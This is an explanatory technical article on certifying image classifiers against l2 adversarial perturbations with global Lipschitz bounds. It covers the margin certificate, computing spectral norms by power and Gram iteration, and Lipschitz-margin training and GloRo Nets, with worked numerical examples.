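# Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo Nets: certifying classifiers against l2 perturbations with a global Lipschitz bound

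## What a Lipschitz bound proves about a classifier

Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo Nets are two methods for training neural-network classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the given input smaller than a stated size can alter the predicted class. Both use the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) puts an upper bound on this constant into the training loss. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), shortened to "GloRo Nets", builds the bound into the network as an extra output that has the highest score whenever the proof fails. After training, the proof takes one forward pass, which the prediction already requires, plus a subtraction and a division.

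These classifiers mostly label images. The network gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A softmax usually then converts the logits into probabilities, but it doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the proofs omit it.

### Attacks and proofs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice, called adversarial perturbations, could make an accurate image classifier fail. They searched for the smallest such change in the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The same l2 size can mean a large change to a few pixels or a slight change to all of them.

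Papers usually fix a radius, ε, and require predictions to stay the same under every perturbation up to that size. Leino and colleagues use the common radii of 0.3 and 1.58 on MNIST (28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits) and 36/255 on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255.

| Radius | All of it in as few values as possible | Spread evenly over the image |
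|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | one pixel changes by 76 grey levels | each of 784 pixels changes by 2.7 levels |
| MNIST, 1.58 | two pixels flip from black to white (three would need 1.73) | each pixel changes by 14 levels |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | one colour value changes by 36 levels | each of 3,072 values changes by 0.65 of a level |

The CIFAR-10 radius is small. A perturbation within it can change at most 1,296 of an image's 3,072 values by one level each, the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image.

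The obvious way to test a classifier is to attack it by searching for a perturbation within ε that changes the prediction. A successful search proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, but a failed search may have been too weak to find a perturbation that exists. Many defences have withstood weak attacks and later failed against stronger ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner used a better attack to break defensive distillation, a prominent defence that trained one network on the outputs of another. They also recall that Athalye and co-workers found many defences accepted at ICLR 2018 to be inadequate soon after the acceptances came out.

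Adversarial training, which feeds attacked inputs back into the training set, has the same gap. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that the worst perturbation around each training input can only be approximated, so the training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The trained network may well be hard to fool, but nobody can tell from the training how hard.

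For networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero), deciding exactly whether any perturbation within ε changes a prediction is NP-complete, and the known exact methods are impractical on networks of useful size. A Lipschitz bound is used for an easier problem, which is to find a radius, not necessarily the largest, within which the prediction cannot change.

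### The certificate

Write F(x) for the vector of logits that the network computes from input x, and fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i. The global Lipschitz constant of F in l2 is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The local Lipschitz constant at x is the smallest number that works for pairs inside a given ball around x. It is never larger than the global constant and can give larger radii, but it varies with x, so each new input needs its own bound. The global constant depends only on the network. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so these methods use a global Lipschitz bound, a number at least as large as the constant, which they compute by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. The proof below still holds with this bound in place of L. It would not hold with the size of the gradient at x, because a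 function can be flat at x and steep a short distance away.

Let j be the predicted class. The margin M is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes:

M = fⱼ(x) − max over i ≠ j of fᵢ(x).

Now add a perturbation δ to the input and pick any rival class i. Call the resulting change in the logit of j by the letter a, and the change in the logit of i by the letter b. Both are coordinates of the change in F, and the whole of that change has length at most L‖δ‖₂. So

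a² + b² ≤ L² ‖δ‖₂².

The gap between j and i was at least M, and it is now at least M + a − b, which is no less than M − (|a| + |b|). What remains is to find how large |a| + |b| can be. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, 2|a||b| ≤ a² + b², and therefore

(|a| + |b|)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2 L² ‖δ‖₂².

Taking the square root gives |a| + |b| ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖₂. The gap after the perturbation is at least M − √2 L ‖δ‖₂, and it stays positive as long as

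‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 L).

Class i was arbitrary, so no other class can overtake j. The number on the right is a certified radius, an l2 distance within which the prediction provably does not change.

The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L‖δ‖₂ bounds the length of the whole output change, so the two logits cannot both move by that full amount. In the worst case, the winning logit falls by L‖δ‖₂/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) derive the factor differently. They write the difference of two logits as the inner product of F with a vector that has +1 at one class, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere, and this vector has length √2. Their version also covers other norms. If both input and output are measured in lp, the factor is 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 1 for l1 and 2 for l∞.

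Take a network with three classes, logits 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and a Lipschitz bound of L = 2. The margin is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8, so the certified radius is 1.8 / (1.414 × 2) ≈ 0.636. A perturbation of that size moves the output vector by at most 2 × 0.636 ≈ 1.27. In the worst case, this lowers the top logit by 0.9 and raises the runner-up by 0.9, so both equal 2.1. On MNIST, this prediction would be certified at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 1.58.

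Failing does not mean that a perturbation of size 1.58 would succeed. It means only that the bound cannot exclude one.

Multiplying the last layer of this network by ten changes the logits to 30, 12 and 5, and softmax then assigns the top class a probability of practically one. The margin grows tenfold, but so does L, so the radius is still 0.64. Higher confidence doesn't by itself make the classifier more robust, because the radius depends on the margin relative to L.

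### The pairwise version

The factor √2 allows for the worst pair of classes that a network with constant L could have. Looking at the actual pairs does better. Let Kⱼᵢ be a margin Lipschitz constant, meaning a bound on how fast the difference fⱼ − fᵢ can change with the input. Class i cannot overtake class j under any perturbation smaller than

(fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x)) / Kⱼᵢ,

and the certified radius is the smallest of these numbers over all rivals i.

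Most classifiers end in a fully connected layer, and there Kⱼᵢ is easy to get. The layer takes a vector of features h(x), multiplies it by a weight matrix W that has one row wᵢ per class, and adds constants. The difference of two logits is then

fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) = (wⱼ − wᵢ) · h(x) + a constant.

Suppose L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. A perturbation δ then moves h(x) by at most L_sub‖δ‖₂, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes the difference between logits j and i by at most L_sub‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖₂‖δ‖₂. So Kⱼᵢ = L_sub‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖₂ is a valid Lipschitz bound for that difference. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer this as an alternative to the √2 form and use it to compute the radii in all their experiments. Leino and colleagues define the margin constant for networks in general and use it in the tighter variant of their construction.

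The pairwise radius is never smaller than the √2 radius, provided that both start from the same L_sub and that L is the product L_sub‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W, the most by which W can stretch any vector. The reason is short. The row difference wⱼ − wᵢ is what the transpose of W makes of the vector with +1 at j and −1 at i. That vector has length √2, and the transpose stretches no vector by more than ‖W‖. Hence ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖₂ ≤ √2 ‖W‖, and Kⱼᵢ ≤ √2 L for every pair: each gap gets divided by the same number as before or by a smaller one. (The proviso matters. If someone obtained a much tighter L for the whole network by other means, the comparison could go the other way.)

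The gain can be large for classes whose weight rows in the last layer are similar. For example, if there are only two classes, with weight rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the difference between the rows has length 0.63, while √2 ‖W‖ is 1.90. The pairwise radius is then three times the radius computed from √2 ‖W‖.

In the example with logits 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, suppose that the pairwise constants are 1.5 against the second class and 2.8 against the third, both below the ceiling of √2 × 2 ≈ 2.83. Dividing each margin by its constant gives candidate radii of 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2 and 2.5 / 2.8 ≈ 0.89. The certified radius is the smaller of these, so it rises from 0.64 to 0.89, and the third class now limits it despite having the lowest logit. When a runner-up's logit tends to rise and fall with the winner's, closing the gap between them takes a larger perturbation than the logits alone suggest.

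### Stable, not correct

The certificate does not depend on the true label. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong around x. An extreme case is a useless network that outputs the same logits for every input. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so no perturbation changes its prediction.

Tsuzuku and colleagues define the margin using the true class instead of the predicted class. The two definitions agree when the prediction is correct. When it is wrong, the true-class margin is negative and gives no radius. This suits training and testing, where labels are available. A deployed classifier must use the predicted class because its inputs have no labels.

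For this reason, papers report both clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies at ε. Leino and colleagues call this verified-robust accuracy (VRA), and Brau and colleagues call it certified robust accuracy (CRA). Many papers also report accuracy under a strong attack. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust lies between the certified and attacked accuracies, because certification can fail on robust inputs and an attack can fail on inputs that aren't robust.

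Randomized smoothing, the best-known alternative, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, it usually reached higher certified accuracy than GloRo Nets but needed tens of thousands of copies per input. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took over ten hours with smoothing and under half a second with a GloRo Net.

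### Why the bound has to enter training

Nearly every standard feed-forward network is Lipschitz (those with ordinary attention layers are the main exception), so the certificate applies to networks that people have already trained, but it is useless for them. Leino and colleagues trained networks in the usual way on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes than CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy was 0.0% on all three. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the same network kept 96.9% accuracy under PGD, a standard gradient-based attack. Its true robust accuracy is therefore somewhere between 0 and 96.9%, and the certificate does not narrow that range.

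The bound is large partly because the usual loss rewards large gaps between logits without penalizing steepness, and the bound multiplies the steepness of every layer. Ten layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 3 give a bound of 59,049. Even a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of about 0.0001, far less than one grey level in one pixel. The true constant may be much smaller than this product, but finding out how much smaller requires measurement.

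A tighter bound would not be enough, because an ordinarily trained network really does have its decision boundary close to many inputs. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiments on a small network for 28 × 28 images, ordinary training gave a median certified radius of 0.012, about three grey levels in a single pixel. An attack on the same network found adversarial perturbations with a median size of 0.97, so even a perfect certificate could not have had a median radius above 0.97. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02. This is larger than the median attack size on the original network, so training must have moved the decision boundary, not just tightened the bound.

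When Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, they also bounded the Lipschitz constant of their networks layer by layer and found the bounds large. They observed that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples and suggested penalizing the bounds in training, but they did not pursue the idea.

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Each guarantee is a lower bound on the norm of the change needed to alter a particular decision. The bound divides the gap between two logits by the largest gradient of their difference, making it a close, local precursor of the pairwise version. They also proposed a matching training penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularization, and reported better robustness with little or no loss of accuracy.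 Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that, for neural networks, the guarantee covered only those with one hidden layer.

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) constrained the layers directly. They kept each weight matrix close to a Parseval tight frame, the counterpart of an orthogonal matrix for non-square matrices, so that each layer's Lipschitz constant would stay below 1. They reported that their networks were about as accurate as the best networks of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a set of house-number photographs), and more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary networks.

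That last finding did not hold up when Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked a Parseval network they had trained on the house numbers. At perturbations of size 0.5, it kept 17.9% accuracy, against 21.0% for a network trained with plain weight decay. They attribute this to batch normalization, a rescaling step between layers, which undid the constraint on the weights because the Parseval method does not account for it. They add that their own training also enlarges the margin. The certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by L, so a method that only limits L controls just one of the two terms.

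## Computing the global bound from spectral norms

To be useful in training, the bound L must be quick to compute and must change with the weights, so that training can reduce it. Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo Nets bound the network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer, as Szegedy and colleagues did, but they use tighter bounds for each layer and update them quickly during training.

### Combining layers

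Let f and g be two functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L₁ and L₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove three rules, which cover nearly every way a network combines its parts:

- Composition, f(g(x)), has a constant of at most L₁L₂. The inner function stretches the distance between two inputs by at most L₂, and the outer one stretches the result by at most L₁.
- Addition, f(x) + g(x), has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, because the two changes may point in the same direction.
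- Concatenation, which places the outputs of f and g side by side in one longer vector, has a constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²). The two changes occupy separate coordinates, so their squared lengths add.

With constants of 3 and 4, the three rules give 12, 7 and 5. A plain chain of layers needs only the first rule, so L is the product of the layers' constants. The pairwise certificate uses the same product without the last layer's constant.

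### The constant of each kind of layer

A dense layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, its kernel, over the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. This is also a linear map, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but the matrix is enormous. A 3 × 3 convolution from 32 channels to 32 channels (a channel is one image-sized array of values) has only 9,216 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its matrix is 32,768 × 32,768, with over a billion entries.

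One shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and take the spectral norm of that much smaller matrix. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that this estimate never exceeds the true norm, and that the true norm is at most √n times the estimate, where n is the largest number of kernel positions that cover any one input value. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9, so the estimate can be too small by a factor of up to 3. Multiplying it by 3 gives a valid bound that may be quite loose.

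Batch normalization rescales each channel to keep its values in a steady range. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean, divides by a running standard deviation σᵢ, multiplies by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a constant. Only the division and multiplication affect distances, so the Lipschitz constant is

max over channels i of |γᵢ| / √(σᵢ² + τ),

where τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A channel with a scale of 1 and a running deviation of 0.01 contributes a factor of 100.

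Treating a convolution and the batch normalization after it as one linear map often gives a tighter bound. For example, suppose a dense layer multiplies its input by a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, and batch normalization then scales the two outputs by 0.1 and 10 to bring them to the same size. Each map has norm 10, so the composition rule gives a bound of 100. But together the maps leave every input unchanged, so their joint norm is 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the joint norm in the residual blocks of their larger network.

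Pooling layers summarize small windows of the image. The maximum of several values has Lipschitz constant 1, and the average of m values has constant 1/√m. If the windows overlap, one input value affects several outputs, and the constant grows by a factor of at most √n, where n is now the largest number of windows that share a value. For separate 2 × 2 windows, the constant is 1 for max-pooling and 1/2 for average pooling. With 3 × 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, up to four windows share a pixel, so the bounds are 2 for max-pooling and 2/3 for average pooling.

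Activation functions act on each value separately, so their Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of the curve. It is 1 for ReLU and tanh. Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/4 for the sigmoid, correcting a value of 1 found in the literature, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. These constants multiply across layers, so twelve GELU layers make the bound 4.3 times larger than twelve ReLU layers would. MinMax, which Leino and colleagues prefer for GloRo Nets, also has a constant of 1.

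A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + φ(x). The identity has constant 1, so by the addition rule the sum's constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. (If φ is linear, so is the sum, and its norm can be computed directly.) The extra 1 compounds with depth. Adding a skip connection around each of ten layers with norm 3 raises the bound from 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million.

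For networks whose skip connections cross in more complicated ways, Luo and colleagues derive a general bound by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. Ten residual blocks in a row have 1,024 such paths. Where all paths meet at a single point, one can bound the parts before and after it separately and multiply the two bounds. Luo and colleagues call this version significantly tighter, but expanding that product gives the same sum over paths, so it saves computation without lowering the bound.

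### Power iteration

The remaining task is to compute spectral norms without building huge matrices. Power iteration needs only the ability to apply the layer and its transpose to a vector:

1. Draw a random vector u and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute v = Wu. The length of v is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Compute Wᵀv, scale it to length 1, and use it as the new u in step 2.

Each round multiplies u by WᵀW. This scales u's component along each right singular vector of W by the square of its singular value, so u gradually turns toward the vector with the largest singular value.

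For W = diag(3, 2), the spectral norm is the largest singular value, 3. Scaling the starting vector (1, 1) to length 1 gives u = (0.707, 0.707). Then Wu is (2.12, 1.41), and its length, 2.55, is the first estimate of the norm. Multiplying by WᵀW = diag(9, 4) turns the direction (1, 1) into (9, 4), and the next estimate is 2.86. One more round gives the direction (81, 16) and the estimate 2.97. The estimates approach 3 but never exceed it, because the spectral norm is the greatest length that Wu can have when u has length 1.

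The transpose step is awkward to program for some layers. For a convolution it requires a transposed convolution with matching padding and stride, and every new kind of linear layer needs its own version. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this by using automatic differentiation, the machinery that already computes gradients for training. Half the squared length of v is

½‖Wu‖² = ½ uᵀWᵀWu,

and its gradient with respect to u is WᵀWu, exactly the vector that step 3 needs. In the example, the expression is ½(9u₁² + 4u₂²), with gradient (9u₁, 4u₂). The programmer only has to supply the forward computation, without the bias, and the same code works for a convolution, a batch normalization or the two together.

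### The shortcut during training

Running power iteration to convergence after every weight update would be slow, so both methods store the vector u for each layer and continue from it at the next training step. Because one update changes the weights only slightly, the old u still points roughly in the right direction, and one or a few iterations are enough to track the change.

In Lipschitz-margin training, computing the next u takes little extra computation. The estimate σ = ‖Wu‖ enters the bound L, and L enters the loss, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to u along with the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is a multiple of WᵀWu. The multiple doesn't matter because the next step rescales the vector to length 1.

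The bound is trainable because it has a gradient with respect to the weights. With u held fixed, the gradient of σ with respect to W is the matrix v̂uᵀ, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Since L is a product of the layers' norms, its gradient is this matrix times L/σ, and lowering any one layer's norm by 1% lowers L by 1%. For diag(3, 2) after convergence, u and v̂ are both (1, 0), and v̂uᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient step that reduces the bound therefore lowers the 3 and doesn't change the 2. Tsuzuku and colleagues consider this an advantage over Parseval networks, which push all singular values towards 1 and so prevent a layer from discarding features it doesn't need.

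Batch normalization is a fixed linear map once the network is trained, but during training it divides by the standard deviation of the current batch, which varies from step to step. As a compromise, Tsuzuku and colleagues use the formula for the trained network during training too, and found that this regularizes the Lipschitz constant effectively.

Batch normalization also causes a problem for the stored vectors. A batch-normalization layer on its own has a diagonal matrix, so u converges to a vector with a single nonzero entry, and the zeros can never grow. Suppose u has settled on (1, 0) for diag(3, 2), and training then changes the layer to diag(3, 5). The estimate stays at 3, although the norm is now 5. Tsuzuku and colleagues fix this by adding a small random perturbation to u at every iteration, after scaling it. The second entry of u then grows by a factor of 25/9 relative to the first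 each time, and within a few iterations the estimate is close to 5.

### Why the final bound needs a fresh computation

Slightly underestimating a layer's spectral norm does little harm during training, where the estimate only guides the weight updates, but it can invalidate a certificate. Using 2.55 instead of 3 for one layer inflates the certified radius by 18%, and the same error in ten layers inflates it fivefold. Leino and colleagues accept such estimates during training provided that the final certificates use a true upper bound, and they run the power method to convergence once the weights are fixed.

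However, convergence can be hard to recognize. On diag(3, 2) with the start vector (0.0001, 1), the first seven estimates all round to 2.000, and later ones climb towards 3. A program that halted when the estimate stopped changing would return 2. A random start makes this unlikely in any one run, but you can't tell from the estimate alone whether it has happened.

Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give a probabilistic error bound, adapted from a result by Friedman. Let Rₖ be the length of WᵀWu in round k, where u has length 1 before the multiplication, so that Rₖ estimates the square of the spectral norm. Let n be the number of inputs to the layer, and let Δₖ = n(Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁). Then the true square exceeds Rₖ by less than

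(Δₖ + √(Δₖ(4Rₖ + Δₖ))) / 2

with probability above 1 − √(2/π), which is about 20%. On diag(3, 2) from (1, 1), the third and fourth values of R are 8.863 and 8.972. With n = 2, the formula allows an error of 1.51, so the squared norm is below 10.48 and the norm below 3.24.

A guarantee with 20% confidence is useless alone, but repetition raises the confidence quickly. Running 128 random vectors and keeping the largest of their upper bounds reduces the chance that the bound is too small to below 10⁻¹². The factor n is a harder problem. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, limiting the error in the squared norm to 1% requires R to change by only about three parts in a hundred million between rounds. Single-precision arithmetic can't resolve a change that small, so the final computation would need double precision.

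### Bounding the norm from above

A singular value decomposition gives all the singular values of a matrix and avoids the problem of a poor start vector, but it is slow. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) propose a faster method, Gram iteration, in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. Each intermediate result is already an upper bound on the spectral norm. The method repeatedly replaces the matrix G by GᵀG, which squares all its singular values. After t squarings, it takes the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) to undo the squaring.

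The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be smaller than the largest of them. This makes the result an upper bound. It converges because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. On diag(3, 2), the two methods close in on 3 from opposite sides:

| Rounds completed | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
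|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

The matrix entries grow very fast. After seven squarings, the 3 has become 3¹²⁸, about 10⁶¹, which is too large for single precision. The algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm in each round, keeps a running total of the norms' logarithms, and uses it to restore the scale at the end. Without the last step, the result would no longer be an upper bound.

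Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, which are hard for power iteration because their largest singular values lie close together.

| Method | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3% | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −0.14% | 10 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −0.0002% | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 rounds | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms |
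| Singular value decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |

Gram iteration converges most slowly when the largest singular values are equal, because its error then only halves each round. For a 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1, the bound is still 1.11 after five rounds and 1.003 after ten. This overestimate shrinks the certified radius but cannot produce a false certificate.

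The bound is differentiable, so it can also be used in training. Delattre and colleagues criticize power iteration for ignoring how u depends on the weights. This omission can matter when u lags behind the weights, but it makes no difference once u has converged, because u then maximizes ‖Wu‖ and a small change in u has no first-order effect. Gram iteration also spreads the gradient over several singular values. For diag(3, 2), the gradients with respect to the singular values 3 and 2 are 0.87 and 0.26 after one squaring, compared with 1 and 0 for converged power iteration.

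Gram iteration needs the full matrix, which is too large to build for a convolution. We can avoid building it by assuming circular padding, where the kernel wraps from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. A Fourier transform then splits the convolution into independent small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and the norm of the convolution is the largest of their norms. The example with 32 channels on a 32 × 32 image becomes 1,024 matrices of size 32 × 32, and a graphics processor can run Gram iteration on all of them at once.

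On the 20 convolutions of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, five rounds of Gram iteration took at most 2.4 milliseconds per layer. On the same layers, 100 rounds of power iteration took 0.04 to 1.1 seconds, and singular value decompositions of the small matrices took 3 to 18 seconds. The values from Gram iteration were within 1% of those from power iteration.

Small errors in each layer's norm compound when the norms are multiplied. For ResNet152, a much deeper network of the same family, Gram iteration gave a product 1.9 times the one from power iteration. The ratio was about 84,000 for an earlier method that runs power iteration on four reshaped versions of the kernel, and about 10⁹⁶ for a fast closed formula. Exact decompositions under circular padding also gave a ratio of 1.9, so little of the excess comes from Gram iteration. The rest comes from the padding or from power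 iteration underestimating the norms.

The 2023 method is weak on padding because it assumes the image wraps around, while most networks surround it with zeros. Delattre and colleagues write that their values for ResNet18 are always higher than those from power iteration with zero padding, but their table includes one layer where their value is lower, 4.39 against 4.41. Power iteration doesn't exceed the true spectral norm, so 4.39 is not a valid upper bound for that layer with zero padding.

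*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) addresses this in two ways. The first multiplies the circular bound by a correction factor that approaches 1 as the image grows relative to the kernel. The second convolves the kernel with its own mirror image, which has the same effect as forming GᵀG. The sum of the absolute values in the result bounds the norm of GᵀG for any image size.

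For example, the absolute values of the one-dimensional, single-channel kernel (1, 2, −1) sum to 4, which is a first bound on the norm. Convolving the kernel with its mirror image gives (−1, 0, 6, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 8, so the next bound is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The norm approaches this value as the signal gets longer, so for this kernel one round already gives the tightest bound that holds for every signal length. With several channels, the method also sums over the channels. A 3 × 3 kernel grows to 5 × 5, 9 × 9 and 17 × 17 in successive rounds, which limits how many rounds are practical.

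To check these bounds, Delattre and colleagues built the full zero-padded matrices for random 3 × 3 kernels on 32 × 32 inputs. They stopped at 32 channels because larger matrices did not fit in memory. Power iteration with 100 rounds underestimated the true norm. The direct method with six rounds was the most accurate of those compared and took little computation.

### What it costs

One round of power iteration passes one extra vector through each layer, like adding one example to the batch. With 128 images per batch, this adds less than 1% to the forward pass's computation. Leino and colleagues likewise say that using few iterations takes about as much extra memory as adding one example.

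Measured training times for whole GloRo Nets rose by much more. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training of the same architecture, and memory per example rose from 2.5 to 3.6 megabytes. The GloRo Net also trained for 800 epochs instead of 115. These figures include the effects of the method's other changes, such as MinMax activations, so they don't isolate the overhead of the bound. The two competing certified training methods took 47.5 and 516.8 seconds per epoch.

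Gram iteration takes more computation than a single round of power iteration. When Delattre and colleagues used it to regularize every convolution of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 31.9 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds without regularization. The same regularization with power iteration adapted to zero padding took 95.0 seconds.

Because the weights no longer change after training, the bound has to be computed only once. Even a method that takes minutes is then practical, so there is little reason to certify with an estimate that approaches the norm from below. The result is a single stored number, or one number per pair of classes in the pairwise version.

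## Lipschitz-margin training

Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), which Tsuzuku and colleagues published in 2018, adds √2 ε L to the logit of every wrong class during training. This is the margin that the certificate requires at radius ε (the paper calls this radius c). If the true class still has the highest logit, the prediction at that image is certified at ε. Later methods have surpassed LMT's results, but many of them still build the certificate's inequality into the loss.

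### The algorithm

For a training image x with true class t, one training step goes as follows:

1. Pass x through the network to get its logits.
2. Compute the Lipschitz bound L from the current weights. One value serves the whole batch.
3. Add √2 ε L to every logit except that of class t.
4. Apply softmax to the shifted logits, if the loss needs probabilities.
5. Compute the ordinary classification loss for label t, and update the weights with its gradient, which also passes through L.

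The shift exists only in training. Afterwards the network predicts from its plain logits.

In the earlier example, the logits are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5 and L = 2. We assume here that the first class is the true one. At ε = 0.3 the shift is 0.85, which raises the other two logits to 2.05 and 1.35, so the first class still has the largest logit. At ε = 1.58 the shift is 4.47, which raises them to 5.67 and 4.97, so the first class has the smallest. This agrees with the certified radius of 0.64, which lies between the two values of ε.

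The agreement is exact. The true class wins after the shift if and only if

fₜ(x) − max over i ≠ t of fᵢ(x) > √2 ε L,

and dividing by √2 L turns this into the statement that the certified radius at x exceeds ε. So an error on the shifted logits means that the network either misclassifies x or fails to certify it. The error rate on the shifted training set is 100% minus the certified accuracy on that set, and if it is zero, the certificate covers every training point at ε.

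Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the true class. It can replace the error count here, as it does in ordinary training. If another class scores at least as high as the true class, the true class has probability at most one half, so the loss at that point is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. An average loss of 0.1 therefore means that at most 0.1/0.693, or about 14%, of the training points are uncertified.

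The shifted loss is also an upper bound on the loss at x under any perturbation of size at most ε, because no such perturbation can reduce the gap between the true class's logit and any other logit by more than √2 ε L.

All this assumes that L is a true upper bound, but the running estimate in step 2 may be slightly too low. It also applies only to training images, and whether test images get similar radii has to be measured. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Kesidis, Miller and Xiang, 2019) shows numerically that margin training can lower accuracy by overfitting the training set.

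A variant based on the pairwise certificate uses smaller shifts, raising logit i by ε L_sub‖wₜ − wᵢ‖₂ instead of √2 ε L. With ε = 0.3 and the pairwise constants 1.5 and 2.8 from the earlier example, the two rival logits rise by 0.45 and 0.84 instead of 0.85 each.

The radius can also vary by class pair or by image. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest requiring a larger radius between humans and cats than between Angora and Persian cats, and a smaller radius, or none, for images that adversarial training has already perturbed.

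### The gradient

Written out, the cross-entropy on the shifted logits is

loss = log(1 + Σ over i ≠ t of exp(fᵢ − fₜ + √2 ε L)).

Let pᵢ be the probability that softmax gives class i after the shift. Raising a rival's logit by a small amount raises the loss by pᵢ times that amount. Raising L by a small amount lifts all the rivals' logits at once, each by √2 ε times that amount, and the rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − pₜ. The derivatives are therefore

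- with respect to the true logit fₜ: −(1 − pₜ)
- with respect to a rival logit fᵢ: pᵢ
- with respect to the bound L: √2 ε (1 − pₜ).

A step against this gradient raises the true logit and lowers its rivals, which widens the margin. The same step also lowers L. In the example, the numbers are:

| ε | Loss | pₜ | Derivative in fₜ | Derivative in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.22 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0 |
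| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1.58 | 3.12 | 0.04 | −0.96 | 2.14 |

Ordinary training does not penalize a large L. Under LMT, the penalty grows with ε and with the number of images that fall short of the required margin. It shrinks as 1 − pₜ approaches zero but never quite disappears, so training keeps enlarging radii that already exceed ε.

The ratio between the last two derivatives is always √2 ε, so lowering L by one unit reduces the loss as much as raising the true logit by √2 ε. These two changes also contribute equally to meeting the certificate's condition at radius ε.

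### Why penalizing the norms is not enough

Weight decay and spectral norm regularization also keep L small, by adding to the loss a constant λ times a measure of the size of the weights. This penalty does not depend on how many training images the network certifies.

Training can also reduce a penalty on L alone without improving robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that a scaling layer at the output can set the Lipschitz constant to any value without changing any prediction. Shrinking all the logits this way lowers L but, as in the earlier rescaling example, leaves every certified radius unchanged. Under LMT, this shrinking raises the loss at points the network already certifies, because the shifted gaps there are positive and shrink with the logits.

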